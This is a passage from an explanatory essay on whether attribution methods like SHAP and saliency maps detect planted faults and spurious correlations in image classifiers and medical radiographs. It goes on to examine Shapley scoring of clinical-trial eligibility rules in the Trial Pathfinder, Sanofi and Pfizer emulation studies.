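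The cognitive model matched individual answers more closely than ordinary machine-learning stand-ins. However, on a measure that penalises extra parameters, two of the three stand-ins fitted better when people had signed scores. It is therefore unclear whether a cognitive model should replace simple agents. Predicting a decision is also an easier use of scores than finding a fault.

### Looking at test examples instead

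A more basic objection is that nobody has shown attributions to be more useful than test examples alone, and that attributions are especially unlikely to reveal how a model behaves on inputs unlike those at hand. Attributions show which parts of particular inputs a model responds to, but an engineer might learn the same thing by looking at how the model handles test examples.

The label bug supports the objection. Chen and colleagues recreated a version of it by randomising dog-breed labels, then trained agents to detect it. An agent that saw the pictures and the model's predictions was right more than 95% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for agents that saw the pictures and attribution maps. The quality testers in the 2020 study who ignored the maps and checked the predicted breeds were therefore using the better evidence. Chen and colleagues could not repeat the spurious-background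 test because the original code was unavailable.

People with SHAP plots found the missing-values fault more often than people with predictions only, which is evidence that attributions can help reveal planted faults. But predictions alone are a weak comparison. An engineer who inspects examples can also sort them, count them and compare groups, and counting the ages would have revealed this fault. A fairer experiment would give both groups the same data and time, and let one group use attributions while the other searches the examples with ordinary tools.

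Later studies have mostly tested whether attributions help people at all. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) found no evidence that attribution maps helped people familiar with machine learning choose between models, though its sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A large experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that no tested attribution method helped people understand a model's failures on one set of images. The proposed reason is that maps show people where to look but not what to see. The maps also failed to help when the regions highlighted for different classes looked alike, however faithful the maps were to the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the wider evidence on users as mixed, and cites several studies in which explanations made people rely more on a model whether or not it was right.

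Of the planted faults, the spurious background is the one attributions have the best chance of helping to find. Ordinary test pictures from the same source would not expose the shortcut, because they all have the matching background and the model gets them right. Adebayo and colleagues proved that their network used the background by testing it directly on pictures of sky and bamboo without any animals. They knew to choose those pictures because they had planted the fault. An engineer who doesn't know about the fault might suspect it from a map that is bright around the dog and dark on the dog itself, and could then run the same test.

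## Spurious correlations in medical images

Someone who knows dogs can tell that a map highlighting the background is a bad sign, but most engineers can't judge a radiograph (an X-ray image) this way. Radiographs also often carry letters and arrows that have nothing to do with the disease. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who is given a network trained to detect arthritis in knee radiographs. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images.

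If she asks whether the network relies on a spurious correlation, she could mean any of three things:

- Does the network respond to a mark that she already suspects?
- Does it respond to a mark that she doesn't suspect?
- Will the link between the mark and the disease fail where doctors use the network?

A researcher who suspects that a network relies on a particular mark can add the mark to some images and run the network again. If she doesn't have a mark in mind, she needs a way to find candidates, and many researchers recommend attribution maps for this. Whether the correlation between a mark and the diagnosis will fail depends on the hospitals, so she can't determine that by analyzing the network alone.

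### Hand radiographs with a planted mark

As in their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues introduced the fault themselves. Their main dataset contains 12,282 training radiographs of hands, which a network sorts into five stages of bone development. In the faulty version, they marked only the pre-puberty images, with a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. They repeated the experiment with knee radiographs and photographs of ten dog breeds.

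They then checked that each network had learned the mark. They took pictures without the mark that the network did not classify as pre-puberty, added the mark, and measured how often the answer changed to pre-puberty:

$$\mathrm{Score} = P\bigl[\hat y(x + m) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\bigr]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the class the network chooses, $x + m$ is the picture with the mark added, and $j$ is the class linked to the mark. They called a network faulty if the score was above 0.85, and sound if it was below 0.1 for every mark and every class.

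The engineer can use this score to answer the question about a suspected mark directly, and measuring it takes very few runs. Suppose she adds the mark to ten pictures and calls the network faulty if at least five answers change. The chance that she wrongly faults a network with a true score of 0.1 is less than 0.2%, and so is the chance that she wrongly clears one with a true score of 0.85.

Adebayo and colleagues then tested what she could have learned from attribution maps. The ideal map for a faulty network highlights only the mark. They produced maps with the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, and compared them using the visual similarity index from their earlier study. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

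| Comparison, hand radiographs with the tag | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, tag present, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty network against sound network, tag absent | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Faulty network against sound network, tag present | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sound network, tag present, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

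The top row shows that the maps highlight a tag that the network uses, and the results for stripes were similar. The blur gave much lower values, between 0.13 and 0.21 on the hand radiographs. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps can't reliably reveal a fault of this kind. However, another table in their appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison under a different name, so the blur result is less certain than the tag result.

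The second row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and inspects only pictures without it. A high value would mean that the faulty network's maps look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning, but on their own scale only guided backpropagation clearly supports this. The other three methods produced maps that differed noticeably between the two networks. Interpreting that difference requires knowing how similar the maps of two sound networks are when training starts from different random weights. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind but don't report this comparison. If two sound networks also score about 0.37, the difference can't be attributed to the tag. The engineer also has no sound network to compare with.

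### False alarms on sound networks

The most worrying result is in the bottom row of the table, where a network that ignores the tag when choosing a class still produces maps that moderately resemble the ideal map for a faulty network. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of the sound network were even closer to that ideal (0.76) than those of the faulty one (0.71). With SmoothGrad on the knee radiographs, the values were 0.48 for the sound network and 0.49 for the faulty one. An engineer who sees a bright tag on a map therefore can't conclude that the network depends on the tag.

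The sound network's maps may resemble the ideal map for several reasons. Some methods may pick out the sharp edges of printed letters. The similarity index is also higher when two maps are dark in the same places, and the ideal map is dark almost everywhere. The sound network may also respond to the tag a little. Adebayo and colleagues judged it sound using a score that counts only changes of class, so the tag could shift the predicted probabilities without often changing the predicted class. The map would then correctly show that the tag affects the probabilities but mislead readers about its effect on the predicted class.

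Attribution methods can also produce false alarms by favouring certain inputs even when the data contain nothing to learn. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this on two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT. They generated sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks, gave each sequence a random label, and trained the models to predict the labels. No model could do better than chance on new sequences. If an attribution method had no preference for position, each of the 20 positions should receive the highest score in about 5% of cases.

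The plain gradient of ModernBERT strongly favoured the first position in sequences of periods and commas. Integrated Gradients was more even across positions but scored periods higher than commas. Kamp and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds, and the pattern was too consistent to be chance in every combination of model, method and dataset. The model with more bias towards positions had less bias towards particular words, so ModernBERT was not less biased overall.

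Some of this bias may come from the models, which can acquire it before or during training. Kamp and colleagues argue that some of it must come from the methods, because different methods gave different results on the same model. But two correct methods can also disagree because they measure different things, as in the copied-columns example. The source of the bias matters little to a user looking for spurious correlations. If the first word often gets the highest score on random data, a high score for the first word on real data is weak evidence of a spurious correlation. The experiment used text, so it doesn't show that maps of radiographs have similar biases, but an engineer could run the same check on radiographs with random labels.

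### When the mark is not in the picture

If an image has no tag, its attribution map can't highlight one. At most, it can highlight the empty corner where a tag would have been.

Often it won't do even that. Suppose $t$ is the brightness of that corner, 0 without the tag and 1 with it, and the faulty network adds $\max(0,\, 2t - 1)$ to its pre-puberty score. The tag then raises the score by 1. In a picture without the tag, the gradient is zero because the function is flat at $t = 0$. Integrated Gradients with an all-black baseline also gives zero, because the corner is as dark as the baseline. Marginal SHAP compares the picture with a population. If a fifth of that population has the tag, the corner gets a score of −0.2, because the missing tag makes the output lower than average. But somebody who doesn't know about the tag would see only a faint negative score on a black corner.

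The impossibility theorem for spurious features doesn't depend on this problem, because it applies even when the feature is present in the picture.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users to compute maps for pictures that contain the suspected mark, and for the class linked to it. This advice helps only with a mark that the user already suspects. However, users may have seen a mark without suspecting it. If a fifth of the training pictures have the tag, a random sample of 20 will include at least one tagged picture about 99% of the time. The comparison without the tag best matches the situation of an engineer who works only with new pictures from another hospital. An engineer with access to the training data would probably see the tag, and would then have to decide whether a bright tag on the map was a false alarm.

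### A study with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, on the same 1-to-5 scale as in their 2020 study. They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, the most influential training pictures according to influence functions, or only the predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept for which the user supplies example pictures.

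| Material (median rating) | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV results tended to reject the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know what to look for, which is correct if "works" means that people reject the network. But SmoothGrad maps made even people without a warning less confident in the faulty network. Those who saw the maps gave it a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions, and the researchers report that the difference is statistically significant.

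The warning did not lower the median for SmoothGrad users. This is evidence against the paper's more optimistic claim that explanations can identify a visible mark if the user knows about it in advance. The maps may contain the information, but these participants didn't use it well enough to reject the network. Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. They all judged dog breeds, so the study doesn't show how radiologists would do.

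### COVID-19 in chest radiographs

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 from chest radiographs with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on similar data. Their 408 positive radiographs came from scientific publications and websites, while all 112,120 negative radiographs came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, could therefore help a network predict the label without using any sign of disease.

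The networks did well on new radiographs from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from the Valencia region in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models lost as much performance, and the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

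According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers used attribution maps only after seeing this drop, to find out which shortcuts had caused it. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows that only one source used, or the edges of the image.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make COVID-19-negative images look positive and positive images look negative. These networks changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but they often added or removed letters and arrows too. The COVID-19 detectors usually classified an altered image as the opposite class. This shows that the changes together were enough to reverse the classification, but not which of them mattered.

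The researchers swapped the letters between positive and negative pictures to test their effect separately. A letter in the style of the positive pictures raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one in the style of the negative pictures lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the picture also raised the predicted odds, so the networks responded to the patient's position.

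The Spanish data showed that the networks fail elsewhere, and the swaps showed that they respond to the letters. The maps alone could not have shown either, because the maps of a sound network often highlight a tag too. They were still useful because they gave the researchers specific marks to test.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use, because a test on outside data can miss a shortcut that also works in that data. For example, their networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both, a network could gain accuracy from sex without detecting the disease. This is a good reason not to rely on outside data alone, but it isn't clear that a map would reveal such a shortcut, because sex affects many parts of a chest radiograph and a map shows where the network responds without identifying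 the feature it responds to.

A map that highlights the right organ can therefore be falsely reassuring. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021) describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which maps from layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted areas that radiologists had also identified as important. Their experiments still revealed a bias in the data.

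### Labels that force a network to use the mark

To judge whether a map is right, researchers need to know what the network uses. Planting a mark doesn't guarantee that they know, because the network can also learn from the rest of the picture. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to the planted-background experiment of 2020 in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They found that a network trained on those pictures was accurate on the animal alone, the background alone and both together, so a map that attributed part of the prediction to the animal could have been correct.

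Their solution is to change the labels as well. In a two-class task, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add a mark to the pictures whose new label is positive. A network that ignores the mark can be right at most $\max(r, 1-r)$ of the time on average. With $r = 0.5$, the original picture carries no information about the label, so a network that is right 95% of the time must be using the mark.

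Zhou and colleagues tried this with photographs of similar bird species and five kinds of artefact: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, and changes of brightness or hue. Of their 100 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate. For these networks, they measured the share of all attribution that fell within the altered region $F$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The share should be close to 1. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the picture on average. Scores spread at random would have put 40% there.

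This measure may be stricter than an engineer needs. If a watermark covers 5% of a picture and its pixels score ten times as high as the others, its share of the total score is only about 34%, yet it would stand out on the map. SHAP's averages are less impressive even by this looser standard, since pixels inside the altered regions scored only about three times as high as those outside.

Even SHAP did better on the more visible watermarks, although engineers need the most help with artefacts they can barely see. The methods also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence. When a network predicts "negative" because there is no watermark, a correct map highlights the place where the watermark would have been, but few maps did.

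When $r$ is above 0.5, the bird also helps to predict the label, so the mark should receive less than full credit. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley's rule to calculate its share. Guessing is right half of the time, so for a perfect network, adding the mark first raises accuracy by 0.5. Adding it after the bird raises accuracy by at least $1 - r$. Dividing the average of these two gains by the total gain of 0.5 gives the mark a share of at least $1.5 - r$. If 70% of labels stay the same, the mark should get at least 80% of the credit.

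SHAP's share for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, but its share for the other artefacts did not follow this pattern. Zhou and colleagues find this concerning because SHAP approximates Shapley values. But SHAP divides up a prediction, while their calculation divides up accuracy, so the two shares need not match. The results at $r = 0.5$ are stronger evidence because they don't depend on this comparison.

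Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method with a "dry run" before any real use. An engineer trains a network that has to use a known mark, then checks that the maps highlight it. Repeating the test with a tag, a blur and a change of contrast shows which kinds of fault the method can miss. Running the method on a network without these faults would show how often it raises false alarms.

### Tracing a mark back to the training data

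If a network learned a mark that is missing from the test picture, the mark must still be somewhere in the training data. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for it there. They first measure how strongly a training picture affected the network's answer on a test picture, by comparing the directions in which the two pictures would push the network's weights $\theta$:

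$$S = \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}},\; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\bigr)$$

where $L$ is the loss on each picture. They then compute the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training picture. The resulting map shows which parts of the training picture connect it to the test picture.

To demonstrate their method, they put a red square on the training pictures of sheep but not on those of cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM, a common method for making attribution maps, highlighted mainly the sheep. The new method highlighted the red square in an influential training picture. Knowing which training picture was influential reveals little here, because all the training pictures of sheep had the square, but the map of that picture points to the cause of the mistake.

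Bacha and George also tested the method on small pictures of dogs, ships and cars, with a coloured patch on between 0% and 100% of the training dogs. As the share of dogs with the patch rose, the method placed more of its highest scores on the patch. But they tested only five pictures at each step, all of ships with the patch added. Because the patch was in these pictures, an ordinary map might have shown it too. The evidence that the method can reveal a mark missing from the test picture therefore comes mainly from the sheep experiment.

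In that example, the network's mistakes on sheep without the square would already warn the engineer. She needs test pictures without the square to see those mistakes, and the new method can then suggest a cause. If all her test pictures had the square, the network would look accurate and she would have no reason to look for a problem.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, trace a correlation to a stage of training instead of a picture. They define the effect of a stage $S$ as

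$$\tau_S = \gamma(x, \theta) - \gamma(x, \theta_{-S})$$

where $\gamma$ measures performance on an input $x$, $\theta$ is the finished model and $\theta_{-S}$ is the model that would have resulted without the updates of that stage. They estimate this difference from a record of the training run, without training again.

They tested it on a network that recognises blond hair in photographs of faces and on Gemma-3, a language model they trained further to detect toxic comments. Hair colour is correlated with gender in the photographs, and toxicity is correlated with words for race, gender and religion in the comments. They divided each training run into ten stages and estimated how much each stage helped the model predict the correlated feature instead of the real label. They then retrained the models without the stages that had the largest effects. Without the top two stages, the face network's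 average log-likelihood for gender fell by 0.113, and without the stage with the most negative effect, it rose by 0.086. The results for the comments went in the same directions.

The retraining supports the estimates, but a fall in this measure doesn't prove that the model relies less on gender. Hair colour and gender are correlated, so a model that has learned less about hair would also be worse at predicting gender. Accuracy on groups where the correlation doesn't hold, such as blond men, would be a better test. Zhang and colleagues also ran the method on chest radiographs from three countries, where its estimates correlated with the retraining results at 0.93, 0.98 and 0.74. That experiment varied the source of the data and used no planted mark.

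To use the method this way, an engineer must already suspect the correlated feature and have labels for it. The method can then help her find the batch of data to inspect or remove. Zhang and colleagues describe its use on large-scale models as an open question, because the calculation then requires a lot of compute.

### Inserting the mark and comparing groups

Zhou and colleagues note that if developers suspect a network relies on a mark, such as a timestamp on cancer radiographs, they can compare its predictions with and without the mark. Any edit to the image might disturb the network, so developers should also test a harmless edit of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did with random patches.

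She can also compare accuracy between groups of real pictures, without editing anything. Suppose 1,000 radiographs include 200 from the pre-puberty stage, and a network calls a picture pre-puberty whenever it has the tag:

| Group (invented numbers) | Pictures | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-puberty, tag | 180 | 180 |
| Pre-puberty, no tag | 20 | 0 |
| Other stages, tag | 40 | 0 |
| Other stages, no tag | 760 | 760 |
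| All | 1,000 | 940 |

The network is 94% accurate overall and always wrong in two of the groups. If every pre-puberty picture had the tag and no other picture did, both of those groups would be empty. The engineer would then have to edit pictures or collect new ones. The first COVID-19 dataset had the same problem because one source supplied only positive pictures and the other only negative ones.

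Some tests for unsuspected marks examine the data before anyone trains a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks that each detect one property of a picture, such as its sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate positive from negative pictures in a COVID-19 dataset, the dataset contains that shortcut. The test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. An attribution map would not show either shortcut well, because a difference in sharpness or contrast can affect the whole picture. However, the test can find only the properties that somebody has built a detector for.

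*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) also recommends checking the data before building a model. It describes software that summarises large collections of radiographs and selects some for a person to inspect. It lists known shortcuts, including patient positioning and text on the images, and warns that adding more data doesn't necessarily remove them.

Whether a correlation will fail still depends on where the network is used. The tag-reading network above would classify every child as pre-puberty in a hospital that prints the tag on all its radiographs, and no child as pre-puberty in a hospital that never prints it. An engineer can ask the radiology department how it labels its radiographs to find out which to expect, and can measure how often the network is wrong by running it on a sample of them with known diagnoses.

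## What happens when an entry rule is dropped from a clinical trial

An engineer can test whether a network relies on a hospital tag by adding the tag to ten radiographs and running the network again, but a drug company can't rerun a clinical trial to test whether an entry rule is useless, because a trial takes years. In *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021) instead did a calculation on existing patient records and used Shapley values to score each rule.

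Entry rules, or eligibility criteria, determine who may join a trial. A rule might exclude anyone over 75 or whose blood test shows weak kidneys. Strict rules are meant to protect patients, but they slow recruitment and leave out people who would take the drug once it is on sale. James Zou, who co-led the study, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021) that designers sometimes just copied the rules of earlier trials.

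### A trial rebuilt from patient records

In a real trial, chance decides who gets the new drug. In ordinary care a doctor decides, so the patients who got the drug may have been healthier from the start. An emulation uses ordinary records to imitate the trial and tries to correct for such differences. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* (2024), a Sanofi study that applied the method of Liu and colleagues to another cancer, follows these steps:

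1. Find patients whose records show that they started either the new drug or the comparison treatment.
2. Keep those who met the entry rules when they started.
3. Give the patients weights that make the two groups alike in their recorded characteristics.
4. Compare how the two groups fared afterwards.

Suppose 20 of 100 frail patients got the new drug and 80 got the comparison treatment. Each of the 20 then counts five times and each of the 80 counts 1.25 times, so frail patients carry equal weight in both groups. Weighting can't correct for anything missing from the records. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a systematic review of 106 emulations and the trials they imitated, found that half of the emulations matched similar patients instead of weighting them.

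The result of a trial or an emulation is often a hazard ratio. The hazard is the death rate among patients still alive, and the hazard ratio is the treated group's hazard divided by the comparison group's. *Visual Analytics for Enhancing the Eligibility Criteria Design of Clinical Trials* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a value below 1 favours the treatment. If 5% of the surviving comparison patients die in a given month and the hazard ratio is 0.8, about 4% of the surviving treated patients die in that month.

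Liu and colleagues built the software Trial Pathfinder with the drug company Genentech and ran it on the records of 61,094 patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer from 280 American clinics. Only 30% of the patients who received the drugs in ordinary care would have met the trials' rules, according to The Stanford Daily's *New AI model could make clinical trials more inclusive* (2021). Limits on laboratory values, such as blood or enzyme counts, often excluded women and older patients. But these limits barely affected the hazard ratio, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*. Relaxing the rules doubled the number of eligible patients on average and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05.

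Liu and colleagues also looked at safety in 22 earlier cancer trials with more than 11,500 patients. Stanford HAI reports that patients withdrew because of side effects at almost the same rate whether a trial's rules were strict or loose. This is some evidence for loosening the strict rules to match the loose ones. It can't justify loosening them further, because the data don't include the kinds of patients that all 22 trials excluded.

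### Entry rules in place of features

Liu and colleagues used SHAP's formula to divide a hazard ratio among the rules of one trial. The value function, $\mathrm{HR}(S)$, is the hazard ratio that the emulation returns when only the rules in $S$ apply. With no rules, the trial is open to every patient with the disease. A rule's score is its average effect on the hazard ratio over every order in which the rules can be added. The scores add up to the hazard ratio with every rule minus the hazard ratio with none.

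This value function doesn't require a choice between marginal and conditional versions, because dropping an entry rule leaves no missing values to fill in. An emulation without the age limit, for example, includes older patients.

A negative score means that the entry rule lowers the hazard ratio on average and so makes the drug look better. (One sentence in the Sanofi study gives the opposite direction, but the study's decision rule is correct.) Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026), in the Pfizer study *Data-driven trial design*, state that entry rules scoring below zero should be kept and the others dropped.

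### Average contribution and the effect of removal

A rule's score is an average over all the protocols that could be built from the list. A company with a finished protocol usually wants to know something narrower, namely what happens if it drops this rule and keeps the rest, or if it drops these five rules together. If $N$ is the full list of rules, $i$ is one rule and $T$ is a group of rules, the company wants

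$$\mathrm{HR}(N \setminus \{i\}) - \mathrm{HR}(N) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathrm{HR}(N \setminus T) - \mathrm{HR}(N)$$

Two small examples show how much these can differ from the score. In both, a higher outcome is better, which keeps the signs simple.

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome with no rules | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome with A only | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome with B only | 1 | 2 |
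| Outcome with A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Score of A | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score of B | 0.5 | 1 |
| Change when A is dropped from the full protocol | 0 | +1 |
| Change when B is dropped from the full protocol | 0 | 0 |
| Change when both are dropped | −1 | −1 |

The first example might be another case of the copied-columns problem, with both rules excluding the same people, one by a blood test for weak kidneys and the other by a diagnosis of kidney disease. Whichever rule is added first improves the outcome by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each scores 0.5. The company could drop either rule without worsening the outcome, but not both.

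In the second example, rule A excludes some patients whom the drug doesn't help and some whom it helps a lot. Rule B already excludes the first kind. Used alone, A raises the outcome by 1. Added to B, it excludes only patients the drug helps a lot, and lowers the outcome from 2 to 1. A's score is the average of these two effects, which is zero, yet dropping A from the full protocol doubles the outcome. Rule B has a higher score, but dropping it from the full protocol doesn't change the outcome.

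Dropping rules that score zero can also lower the outcome. Suppose there are three rules, A, B and C, and the outcome is 2 with A and C, 2 with B and C, 1 with all three, and 0 with any other set. Across the six possible orders, adding A changes the outcome by 0 three times, by +2 once and by −1 twice, so A scores 0. By symmetry, B also scores 0. Dropping either one from the full protocol raises the outcome from 1 to 2. But a company that dropped every rule without a favourable score would drop both, leaving only C and lowering the outcome to 0.

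### The objection to reading zero as "no effect"

Bilodeau and colleagues use this study as their example of a misread attribution. They quote Liu and colleagues as writing that Shapley values near zero belong to "eligibility criteria that had no effect on the hazard ratio". They object that this is a claim about what would happen if a criterion were dropped, and that by their impossibility theorem such a claim may be no more reliable than a guess.

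Bilodeau and colleagues overstate what the theorem covers, because an entry rule is either on or off and the theorem excludes yes/no features. An adjustable limit, such as a maximum age anywhere between 60 and 90, would be closer to their setting.

The objection is still right, and we can show this without the theorem. With two rules, A's score is the average of its effect alone and its effect when added to B. If the first effect is $-t$ and the second is $t$, the score is zero for any $t$. The difficulty arises only because rules interact. If each rule had the same effect in every protocol, its score would be the effect of adding it, and a company could find the effect of removing any rule by changing the sign of its score.

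The 2022 review *Artificial Intelligence for In Silico Clinical Trials* repeats this misreading, describing Shapley scores of this kind as estimates of the change in hazard ratio from dropping a single entry rule.

A rule can also score near zero because it excludes very few patients. In Pfizer's data on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), the rule against HIV infection excludes about 0.5% of the starting population. Including these patients would barely change the average, even if the drug did nothing for them. The Sanofi researchers did not judge rules that excluded less than 5% of patients, which seems a sensible precaution.

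### Evaluating the relaxed protocol directly

Liu and colleagues have a good reply, because their software, Trial Pathfinder, can run any protocol, so nobody has to infer the effect of a relaxed protocol from scores. Sheng and colleagues note that the software returns the number of eligible patients and the hazard ratio for a given set of rules.

The two main results, that relaxed protocols doubled eligibility and lowered the hazard ratio, must have come from runs of this kind. The scores add up to the difference between all rules and none, so in general they don't give the hazard ratio of a protocol that keeps some of the rules, and they don't count patients. The results therefore don't depend on anyone reading a near-zero score correctly. The scores were used only to choose which protocol to try. If they had led to the choice of rule C alone, as in the three-rule example, the evaluation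 would have exposed the mistake.

The claim about single rules is less well supported, because a good result for the relaxed protocol doesn't show that each dropped rule was harmless. Removing one rule may have helped while removing another hurt. A designer who wants to drop only the limit on bilirubin (a blood marker of liver function) needs a run that removes that limit and keeps everything else the same.

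The broad statement of "no effect" could be defended by showing that the hazard ratio varies little across protocols. If it stays within a range of 0.03 over every possible protocol, then removing one rule or several can't change it by more than 0.03. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* cites a simulation of lung-cancer trials, apparently this one, as finding that hazard ratios varied little between combinations of rules. That would support "no effect" much better than a score of zero does, though how well depends on how many combinations the simulation covered.

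Removing rules also takes fewer runs than estimating Shapley scores. For a protocol with 29 rules, measuring the effect of dropping each one takes 30 emulations, one with the full list and 29 with a single rule removed. Dropping every possible pair takes another 406. Adding the rules in a single random order also takes 30 emulations, but a usable Shapley estimate averages over many orders, and exact scores would need all $2^{29}$ protocols, about 537 million. The scores become useful when a company is looking for a larger group of rules to drop and can't try every group.

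A search for entry rules could still use the outcomes directly. In *A data-driven approach to optimizing clinical study eligibility criteria*, Fang, Liu and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available improvement at each step, to find a combination of rules that balances recruitment, safety and diversity. Sheng and colleagues let clinicians browse the results of about 5,000 candidate protocols, including the risks to kidneys and liver.

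A direct evaluation can still make the relaxed protocol look better than it is if researchers use the same records to choose the rules and evaluate the result. If two protocols are equally good and their hazard ratios are estimated independently, each with a standard error of 0.1, the lower estimate will on average be 0.056 below the true value, about as much as the improvement that Liu and colleagues report. Real protocols share many of their patients, which reduces this bias, but the method chooses among far more than two protocols, which increases it. Choosing the rules on half of the records and evaluating them on the other half would remove the bias.

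### Myeloma, asthma and COPD

The Sanofi researchers emulated nine trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and measured the time until the disease got worse or the patient died. Makgoeng and colleagues emulated two trials of dupilumab, one in asthma and one in COPD, and compared how often patients had flare-ups. Both teams evaluated the reduced protocols directly. The table shows three of the myeloma trials and both trials Pfizer emulated. The myeloma results are Sanofi's from the Flatiron Health database. Lower ratios favour the drug, and the number of patients is in brackets.

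| Trial | Ratio in the real trial | Emulation, all usable rules | Emulation, reduced rules | Emulation, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASTOR (myeloma) | 0.39 | 1.08 (203) | 1.06 (237) | 1.12 (442) |
| NIMBUS (myeloma) | 0.48 | 1.22 (113) | 0.91 (282) | 1.06 (456) |
| APOLLO (myeloma) | 0.63 | 0.64 (141) | 0.47 (228) | 0.70 (554) |
| BOREAS (COPD) | 0.77 | 0.51 (4,333) | 0.35 (118,739) | 0.65 (388,051) |
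| QUEST (asthma) | 0.54 | 0.48 (115,761) | 0.43 (219,580) | 0.61 (915,154) |

Dropping every rule raised the ratio in eight of the nine myeloma trials. The reduced protocol, which drops only the rules the method selects, had a lower ratio than the full protocol in eight trials, and in the ninth the method removed nothing. On average, the method removed two rules, added 47 patients and lowered the ratio by 0.12. Some of this improvement probably comes from the selection bias described above, since both teams chose and evaluated the rules on the same records. The estimates are also rough. For APOLLO, the 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 1.05 under the full protocol and from 0.32 to 0.70 under the reduced one.

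Makgoeng and colleagues write that their estimates changed by less than 10%, but their figures for COPD fall from 0.51 to 0.35, a drop of 31%. The lower figure makes the apparent benefit larger, but a company that assumed 0.35 when planning a trial would recruit too few patients if the true figure is closer to the real trial's 0.77.

The first two columns of results point to a bigger problem. CASTOR found that the drug cut the hazard by 61%, while the emulation found no benefit. The Sanofi researchers reported that only three of the nine emulations in the Flatiron records reproduced the trial's finding, and only one did in a second database, Optum. A removal run gives the exact effect of a rule within the emulation, but if the emulation gets the drug's effect wrong, the result is weak evidence about a real trial.

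Missing records can also make a rule appear to have little effect. About 40% of the myeloma patients in the Flatiron data had no general fitness score. To avoid losing too many patients, the researchers counted them as eligible, so the fitness rule could not exclude any of them. The researchers still found the rule worth keeping in eight of nine trials. Laboratory values were missing for between 13% and 34% of patients, so a weak effect of a laboratory limit may partly reflect gaps in the records. Records from the other database, Optum, supported dropping the rules on HIV, heart problems and earlier lung disease, while Flatiron's were inconclusive on all three.

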